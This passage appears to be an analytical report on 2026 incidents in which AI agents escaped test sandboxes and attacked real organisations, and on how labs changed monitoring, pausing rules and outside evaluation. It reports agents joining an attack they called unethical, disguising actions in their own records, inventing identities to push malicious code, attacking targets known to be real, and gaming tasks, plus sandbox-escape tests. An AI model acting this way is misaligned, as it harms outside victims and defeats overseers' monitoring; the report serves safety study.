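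Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. Those that did mostly had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly took part in it. In their written reasoning, they often described the attack as unethical or outside their task, but they went ahead because it might help the other agents.

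In July, OpenAI had said that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did so mostly to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes within hours of setting up the board, but they assumed in their reasoning that the program would also check how they had obtained a code. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

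At least 20% of the agents studied showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions an agent had successfully disguised. The disguises were all small, and the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, not people. Still, a monitor that saw only the recorded actions could have missed some of them. The agents did not similarly try to hide their reasoning, which helps explain why OpenAI's monitors did so well in hindsight.

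The researchers took no payment for the review and spent only six days on site. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings, but they wrote that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier events in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, or OpenAI's planned changes, and they had not seen the company's report. OpenAI's estimate about its monitoring therefore rests on its own analysis.

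### Sandboxes that were open from the start

OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to get online. In most of the other cases, somebody had left a barrier open, and AISI's tests had no barrier.

| Model's developer | Who supplied the test environment | Internet access intended | What happened to the barrier |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| OpenAI (Hugging Face attack) | OpenAI | Only through the download service | Failed: agents exploited flaws in the service |
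| Anthropic | Irregular | None | Misconfigured |
| OpenAI (separate case) | Irregular | None | Misconfigured |
| Meta | Irregular | None | Misconfigured |
| Google | Irregular | Apparently none | Apparently misconfigured |
| Moonshot AI | Frontier Security | Restricted | Misconfigured, and the model exploited the gap |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | Open | Never meant to block the internet |

Anthropic began checking its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs belonged to three incidents, the earliest from April. In each incident, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but it did.

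The three models involved behaved differently. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. Each time, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet must be simulated. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model. That seems fair for the open connection, but less convincing for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 carried on.

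Meta made a shorter statement in early August. According to Shepparton News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by the testing company Irregular had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another organisation's service. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which anyone can download, reached GitHub while an outside company, the American start-up Frontier Security, was testing it for defensive work. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, traces the escape to a network misconfiguration in sandbox software from the British institute. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether to blame the model or the set-up. The case is little evidence of how Moonshot isolates agents in its own work,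 but it shows that a lab that releases a model openly has no control over the sandboxes other people put around it.

AISI had given its agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI discovered the incident on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained it within about an hour. It found no resulting harm.

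AISI's sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, as intended, and no agent tried to break out. But nothing comparable protected everyone else on the internet.

### One supplier behind four labs

Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests models for several leading labs before release. It built the test environments in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, and in one of OpenAI's. Much of the trouble therefore came from a single supplier, so these cases shouldn't be counted as four labs each failing to build a good sandbox.

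Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how one scenario affected several customers. In it, a model had to play a malicious employee at an invented company and steal data from the company's database. Irregular had checked that the company's name was not in use but missed a little-known website that shared it. The environment was also connected to the internet by mistake. In a handful of runs, models gave up on the simulated company and attacked the real one, whose security was weak enough for most leading models to break in. Irregular estimates that such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot among records full of legitimate practice attacks.

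Irregular describes the disclosures as a single underlying issue from one scenario, but Anthropic describes three incidents from three different scenarios. Only one scenario involved the unlucky name, but all three had an open connection. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had tested it before the runs began.

This is a failure at the third step of the five-step scale, where a sandbox cannot be off without the operator knowing. Anthropic, the operator, believed that network isolation was on and told the models so. The false assurance made matters worse because the models, told that everything they could reach was part of a simulation, mostly acted as if it were.

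In DiMaggio and Powell's account of normative pressure, professionals carry good practice from one employer to the next. A shared supplier can spread a faulty set-up in the same way. The same mistake reached all the labs without any of them needing to copy another. Frontier Security's use of the British institute's software had a similar effect on a smaller scale, since a gap in a shared tool can appear wherever people use it.

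Warnings can also spread through the same connections. Anthropic notified Irregular of its findings on 27 July, and Irregular alerted OpenAI two days later, according to OpenAI (2026). A lab with a private test environment would have had to find the fault alone. Irregular also plans a white paper on safe testing, which could change practice at several labs at once if its customers adopt it.

### A case that stayed private

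In May, before any of the public disclosures, Google's Gemini guessed passwords to get into three companies' websites during one of Irregular's tests. Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal approached it in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Google said this was not misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended, because the model had mistaken the sites for part of the test and stopped each time. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) noted that Google had been one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse.

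Google may well be right about its model, but that was a poor reason to stay silent, because the open connection at Irregular endangered every customer regardless of Gemini's motives. If Google knew about it in May, disclosing it publicly then could have led other labs to check their own tests two months earlier. Granovetter's point about pluralistic ignorance applies to faults as well as good practice, since each lab could think its sandboxes worked because nobody had reported a failure.

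A lab's silence also matters to the victims, who may find out only if the lab tells them. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, though Hugging Face had detected its attacker before OpenAI made the connection.

### Ordinary security failure or a warning about the models

In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), security specialists at the Black Hat conference in August said that agents had left their test environments before, but that they were surprised by how few controls the labs had for noticing. Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in the AISI incident attacked real targets, given that they had open internet access and the filters were off. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

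The details strongly support this reading. OpenAI gave many agents a shared login and let a test continue after an alert. Irregular and Anthropic assumed a connection was closed without checking. A human intruder could have exploited the same mistakes. Separate logins, tested network rules and having someone monitor the system are all old remedies.

Others thought the models' behaviour was the more important lesson. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and, CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports, concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. One of the outside investigators also called it a "warning shot" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers argued that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

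On this view, a gap in the sandbox explains how an agent got out but not why it then attacked an outsider. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that they often described as wrong in their own reasoning. AISI's agent invented false identities without being instructed to deceive. The institute suspects that a badly written task encouraged some of this by leading agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed. Even Willison's remark depends on a view of the models, because an agent attacking outsiders is unsurprising only if one already expects agents to behave that way.

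Some evidence also counts against a gloomy version of this reading. Some of OpenAI's agents found the message board and refused to take part. Gemini stopped, and so did the newest of Anthropic's three models. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, which suggests the behaviour depended heavily on the test conditions. Even that reduction may be too small for a lab that runs tens of thousands of agents at once. A hundredth of the 700 attackers would be seven, and a single agent's request for help started the July message board.

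The two readings are compatible, because OpenAI's security failures may have helped to produce the behaviour. Training rewards a model for completing a task, which makes whatever it did to complete the task more likely in future. OpenAI found that some agents had been rewarded for completing training tasks by breaking into parts of the system they were not supposed to touch. Such probing became more common during one training run. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. A training sandbox with security holes could therefore teach a model to look for them, and the model would keep doing so after moving to a better sandbox.

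## What the labs changed and whether they copied each other, August to December 2026

Once OpenAI understood that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped the research-cluster runs that let frontier models execute code or use tools to reach the internet. According to OpenAI, engineers fairly soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each suspended job to decide whether it could safely resume. On 18 August, the company described the security rules that this work must now meet.

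The rules are specific and dated, so readers can look for signs that other labs copied them. If another lab adopted the same rule a few weeks later and explained why, that would be good evidence that OpenAI's response was becoming a standard.

### OpenAI's new rules for its own agents

OpenAI now requires a stronger sandbox for any code that a model writes and for other untrusted code. The rule also covers software that only processes a model's output, because an attack hidden in that output could take over the software. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement how much stronger the new sandboxes are, so outsiders can't compare them with the old ones or with another lab's.

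The network changes more directly address July's failure, in which agents reached the internet by taking over a single download service. OpenAI has since designed its networks so that breaking into one job or supporting service doesn't by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced accounts' permanent permissions. It is building automated attacks, run by its own models, to test the barriers continuously.

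Monitoring expanded too. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detects a problem.

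This monitoring is required whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks). For Astra, it covers every use of tools.

The pause rule may matter more than the detectors, because in June staff let the test continue after an alert. Under the new rule, the activity stops unless someone can show the alert was wrong. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

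### What the rules cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference, which means running a model rather than adjusting its weights, takes roughly 20% more computing power than the inference alone. A lab that uses 100 units of computing power for inference and monitors half of it would need about 10 more units.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in August. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

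Rogers's theory predicted that internal protections would spread slowly, and their cost helps explain why. Monitoring inside a lab uses compute every day, and a rival that skips it can use that compute for research. Free monitoring code wouldn't help much, because most of the cost comes from running the monitors.

OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to want the same rules for everyone. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require all frontier model developers to secure their systems, and cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards. The attack is good evidence of this need, whatever OpenAI's motives.

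OpenAI's explanations of why it acted are slightly inconsistent. According to Fortune, it told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company presented them as part of a broader tightening. But OpenAI's own announcement listed two developments that had made the work more urgent, first the attack and then Astra's hacking ability. This makes copying harder to identify, since a rival whose model reaches Astra's level might adopt similar rules without having studied OpenAI's.

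### A second escape and the November statement

Another escape followed the August rules. OpenAI's monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Either the new network design had failed within about five weeks or it did not yet cover that run. The monitoring did catch the escape, and OpenAI paused far more than the job involved.

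OpenAI added further measures over the next two months. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal is based on safety cases, which industries such as aviation use to argue in detail, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called the requirement an aspiration for now. On 23 October, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described training and testing in offline environments.

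OpenAI summarised the new arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model goes through research, use by employees and public release, and must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, models train without live internet access, and teams of other models try to break out of the same environments. Once tests have checked a model's behaviour and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. The strictest isolation therefore applies only during research, and OpenAI must rely more on monitoring afterwards.

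The November arrangements also respond faster than August's. If a research model reaches the internet, the system now pauses the work automatically instead of waiting for staff to assess an alert. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that carries out the pause. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself breaks down.

That last feature belongs to the third step of the five-step scale, which requires that the operator always know when protection is off. OpenAI has applied this principle more strictly to its own research than to Codex, which warns customers if its sandbox lacks the necessary support. The company did not claim that its research sandboxes were impossible to breach, and EconoTimes reports that it believes isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

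### Anthropic and the other labs

Anthropic initially said, in August, that its guardrails prevented the sort of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's findings from the summer that Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real.

By the end of November, Anthropic had also announced a delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Maundrill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI had already paused work on Astra on 7 August. The two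 companies stopped different kinds of work and gave different reasons.

It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the main Chinese labs rebuilt their internal sandboxes. Meta promised a full retrospective in August. Google defended its model's conduct, which is a separate matter from how it isolates models. Moonshot AI had less reason to change anything, because Kimi K3 got out of another company's test environment. Demis Hassabis and xAI founder Elon Musk backed Amodei's call in September for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), but their support doesn't show whether their labs changed their sandboxes.

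The table compares the dates of public announcements, except that Anthropic's review of its records is dated from when work began. A change that a lab didn't announce at the time would be dated too late or missing from the table.

| Practice | First to announce | Follower | Lag in weeks | Evidence of influence |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Investigating tests for attacks on real systems | OpenAI, 21 July | Anthropic, 23 July | 0.3 | Strong: Anthropic began two days after OpenAI's disclosure |
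| Promising outside evaluators employee-like access | Anthropic, September | OpenAI, 12 September | Under 2 | Strong: OpenAI's promise answered Anthropic's |
| Placing evaluators inside the company under a wider programme | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, 16 November | 4.6 | Mixed: both had also made a joint pledge |
| Pausing or delaying work on a new model to improve security | OpenAI, 7 August | Anthropic, 30 November | 16.4 | Weak: different work, different stated reasons |
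| Stronger internal sandboxes and divided networks | OpenAI, 18 August | None established | – | None |
| Pausing unless staff clear a serious alert within 30 minutes | OpenAI, 18 August | None established | – | None |

The quickest responses were searching old records and making a promise, both of which a lab can start without rebuilding anything. This fits the history of browsers, where the delay depended largely on how much work a follower had to do. Slower changes may not be visible yet. A lab that began redesigning its research network in August might not have finished by December, and it may prefer not to describe its defences in public.

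### Incident reports and shared suppliers

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were already pressing OpenAI for details of what had happened there, and OpenAI promised a technical report "for everyone" without giving a date. The next day, the head of Hugging Face, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". He had asked OpenAI's executives to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence and to release the details for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

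OpenAI presented its findings at the Black Hat conference and published the full report on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company thought sharing the lessons was important as AI reached a new level of capability. By then Anthropic had finished its own search. A short announcement had been enough to tell Anthropic what to look for, but a lab redesigning its networks would have needed the full report.

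A supplier that works with several labs can warn them faster than a public report can. Irregular, for example, alerted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. It has since begun publishing detailed explanations of the incidents, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, so labs that don't use its services can learn from them too.

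Evaluators that work with several labs could pass on good practice in the same way, but confidentiality limits what they can repeat. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each one, and the companies decided what non-public information the public report could contain. METR staff may therefore see that one lab has solved a problem that another still has and be unable to tell the second lab how, though they can still ask it better questions.

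The labs have also exchanged findings directly. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Anthropic said that such tests work better when organisations compare findings, according to VentureBeat. But those tests covered how the models behaved, which a lab can let a rival examine without revealing anything about its research network.

### Letters, joint statements and an industry body

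In DiMaggio and Powell's theory, professionals also carry ideas between employers. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives much of the credit to two outside groups, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards. Guidelight includes Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. Former employees can thus influence both their old company and its rivals.

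The letter helped spread the mild term "pacing". Axios reported that all the frontier companies had settled on it by 19 August, but pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping. A shared term makes it easier for labs to agree in public, but each can mean something different by it. For example, OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's November delay both count as pacing.

The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious place for labs to compare sandboxes. Its members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 it announced that they had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. An engineer could describe a failed network design there without publishing instructions for attackers. Because these exchanges are private, an outsider who later saw two labs adopt the same design couldn't tell whether it had spread through the forum.

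Joint statements are easier to trace because they show what each company promised and when. The most relevant is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord complicates the best example of one lab apparently following another, in which outside evaluators came to work in the labs' offices.

### Outside evaluators move into the labs

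Labs used to give outside testers a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, was preparing to do embedded evaluations itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still sound, because a tester who sees only the finished model can't check the sandbox in which it trained.

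Amodei had made a similar case earlier that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access so they could check safety practices and report incidents. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. A passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) adds that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now." According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising the same.

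Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that six people received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). The company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

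OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Evaluator and host | Task | Terms |
| :- | :- | :- |
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks and publish the results | Employee-like access; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
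| Apollo at OpenAI | Assess whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

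OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides each request for more access, although Transluce can publish its requests and OpenAI's decisions. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but concluded that they did not fulfil Altman's promise. He reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

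Broader access also has limits. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks after the Anthropic placement began. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because competitors could use the confidential details to move faster. The assessment was about the speed of research rather than sandboxes, but the same motive could apply to security, since competitors could use a sandbox that lets a lab train stronger agents safely and attackers could use the details of how it works.

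Gyges doubts that METR can be a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. These are serious objections to METR as an auditor, but the same ties may help spread good practice, because people who know each other across several labs exchange ideas easily.

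OpenAI's work is mostly about how models behave and whether monitors detect it, rather than how hard it is to break out of a sandbox. So evaluators who move between the labs are likely to learn more about monitoring than about isolation.

### Imitation or parallel negotiation

Altman's pledge looks like imitation because it used Anthropic's idea, came within two weeks and answered a public challenge. It is less clear whether the November agreements were also imitation. OpenAI presented them as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic cited both its own September promise and the Accord.

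Both companies had already worked with outside evaluators. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys labs about safety, that METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) had tested its o3 model before release. In an early three-week placement at Anthropic, a METR employee attacked the company's systems for monitoring its internal agents. In March, METR (2026) described that exercise as a way to develop good practice for embedding evaluators, and invited other developers to get in touch. After the Hugging Face attack, but before Anthropic made its pledge, OpenAI hosted three outside investigators.

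Evaluators also shaped the agreements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed on 30 September that evaluators verify or disprove specific safety claims made by a developer. Apollo's work at OpenAI takes this form, with claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion." If several labs end up with similar arrangements, it may be because they negotiated with the same few organisations.

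OpenAI's announcement also came only 32 days after Anthropic's. In that time OpenAI would have had to settle access, staffing, redactions and a dispute procedure with four organisations, so some of the talks probably began earlier. OpenAI most likely imitated the promise and negotiated the contracts separately. A better test will come in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a fuller assessment. If OpenAI then grants the employee-like access that Anthropic gave METR, the case for imitation will be stronger.

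### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Formal agreements matter more if staff are afraid to talk informally. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

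The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the way of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and enforce it in a way that frightens people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR five weeks later, so the dispute does not show that OpenAI wanted to keep METR out.

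The dismissals expose a weakness in the idea that professionals will carry good practice from lab to lab. Korbak and Balesni are examples of how that can work. In 2025, when Korbak was at AISI and Balesni at Apollo, they led the writing of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, with co-authors including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The paper urged developers to preserve and study their ability to monitor models' written reasoning. OpenAI later made such monitoring a central part of its response to the Hugging Face attack. But people with this experience also know the most about a lab's weaknesses, and in helping an outside evaluator, they may reveal something their employer considers secret.

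OpenAI's agreement with Apollo sets that boundary more explicitly. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement. The procedure gives employees a clearer idea of how their statements will be used, but it also lets OpenAI influence which statements reach other labs.

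## Tests of agent sandboxes and the dispute over whether they are enough, July to December 2026

Security firms and independent researchers ran most of the public tests of sandboxes, examining products that anyone can install, while the evaluators who moved into the labs in autumn 2026 mostly study how models behave. On 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that leading coding agents were less secure than their makers claimed. Later tests compared products and added to a dispute over whether any sandbox can contain a model that is good at hacking.

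### Four sandboxes against six attacks

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, dated 14 September, describes a trial of four sandboxes. TNG, a German consultancy that sells software and AI services, built two of the four itself.

The testers made a fake app containing a file of API keys (passwords that let programs use online services) and invented user data, and put a folder of fake secrets outside the project. They ran an agent on models that included Claude Opus and Sonnet, gave it a list of attacks and told it to escape. They turned off the agent's approval prompts so that only the sandbox could stop it. The agent tried to read the keys, read files outside the project, change or delete files there, reach the internet, send data out and run dangerous commands.

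| Sandbox | Maker | What held | What failed or needed care |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox, on a Mac | Anthropic | Changes to files outside the project | Reading and network access; the agent sent out the whole file of keys |
| Nono | Open-source project | Isolation enforced by the kernel | Could not hide a single file in a permitted folder on Linux; network limits needed careful set-up |
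| OMAC | TNG | The keys, files outside the project, and the network | No failure listed |
| Docker-based container | TNG | The keys, the host's files, and the network | The agent erased the container's own files |

TNG concluded that none of the four sandboxes blocked every attack, but that any of them was better than no sandbox. The second claim is more reliable, since every sandbox stopped at least one attack. The ranking is less reliable because TNG did not publish a result for each of the 24 pairings of sandbox and attack, or say how many times it tried each one. It also listed no failure for OMAC, its own product, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that no sandbox blocked every attack. OMAC builds its rules by asking the user questions, so its results may depend on what the testers chose to allow.

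The result for Claude Code probably also reflects the test conditions. TNG had turned off the prompt that normally appears before a command contacts a new site. Someone who leaves an agent working overnight might do the same, so the test is realistic, but it doesn't show what happens when a user keeps the prompts on and reads them.

The agent destroyed everything inside the container but did not affect the host machine, so it is also debatable whether the container failed. A company that can rebuild the container in a minute loses little, but a developer with a day's unsaved work inside loses a lot.

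On 23 November, Kudelski Security published another comparison, *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), which covered nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and NVIDIA's OpenShell. Kudelski sells penetration tests, incident response and advice on AI security, so it gains when companies worry about their agents, though it doesn't make any of the four tools. Only nono appears in both firms' comparisons, so a buyer can't use them together to choose between, for example, Claude Code's sandbox and Docker's.

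### Products that share a design but not its strength

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), an academic-style study, went into more detail than these trials. It examined five products on the same Linux server, each with its default settings. Andronchik and Lokhmakov, who list the technology ventures fellows.tech and Orbitalab as their affiliations, released their code, so others can repeat the measurements.

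They looked at six properties: how much of the host a sandbox exposes, what information leaks into it, whether extra protections can be added, its record of published flaws, how quickly it picks up fixes, and how thoroughly its developers fuzz it (feed it huge amounts of malformed input to see what breaks).

In one count, they took 14 features of an operating system kernel that have been linked to past attacks and checked how many a program inside each sandbox could reach.

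| Product | Type of isolation | Features reachable (of 14) | How the product updates its isolation software |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 5 | Continuously |
| E2B | MicroVM | 7 | Default version 399 days old if self-hosted; unknown for the cloud service |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 11 | Every one to three months |
| Daytona | Container | 11 | Through Docker, with recent fixes included |
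| arrakis | MicroVM | 12 | Last updated in February 2025 |

The three microVM products expose between 7 and 12 of these features, and one of them, arrakis, exposes more than Daytona, the container. This doesn't make arrakis weaker than Daytona, because a program that takes over a microVM's own kernel still has to escape the microVM. But the range is wide enough that the label "microVM" alone is a poor guide to what a customer is buying.

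Products varied even more in how quickly they updated their isolation software. The software's developers usually had a fix ready on the day they disclosed a flaw, but products took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt a newer version. Customers of E2B's cloud service could not find out which version they were using. Prasakis notes that E2B and Vercel Sandbox both use Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software. A label such as "built on Firecracker" does not show how old a product's copy is.

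The software underlying microsandbox had no published security flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov treated this as missing information rather than evidence of security. They left the software out of their ranking on that property because its developers ran no fuzzing programme and no academic study had examined it.

Their study did not cover attacks on the systems that manage sandboxes or try to exploit unpublished flaws, so good results on all six properties would not rule out an escape like the one at OpenAI in July.

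### When a capable model does the attacking

Whereas TNG had models attack sandboxes to test the sandboxes, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) measures how well the models can escape. In its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, each model tries to get out of a container. The tasks have five grades of difficulty, and each model attempts each task five times. Each container sits inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined.

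The two kinds of test are related because whether an escape succeeds depends on both the model and the sandbox. A sandbox that held against one model in March may not hold against a better one in September. A result that doesn't name the attacking model is therefore hard to use.

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber had escaped three times from the kind of virtual machine its tester would normally use as a sandbox. Trail of Bits sells security reviews and had early access to the model. The security writer Bruce Schneier shared the result in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), commenting, "It won't work".

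The test covered one person's machine, which ran general-purpose virtual machine software with many features an attacker could target. MicroVMs leave out most of those features. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a sandbox that records an agent's actions, uses the Firecracker microVM partly for that reason. The test is therefore good evidence against ordinary virtual machines but weaker evidence against microVMs.

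OpenAI's own testing narrows that gap somewhat. After rebuilding its research environments, the company set its strongest models to attack them. In October, it reported that the models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. It also found these problems before an outsider did. OpenAI had a commercial reason to show that it was taking security seriously, but the result is more believable because admitting that hardened machines had failed was unflattering.

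### Why the name tells buyers so little

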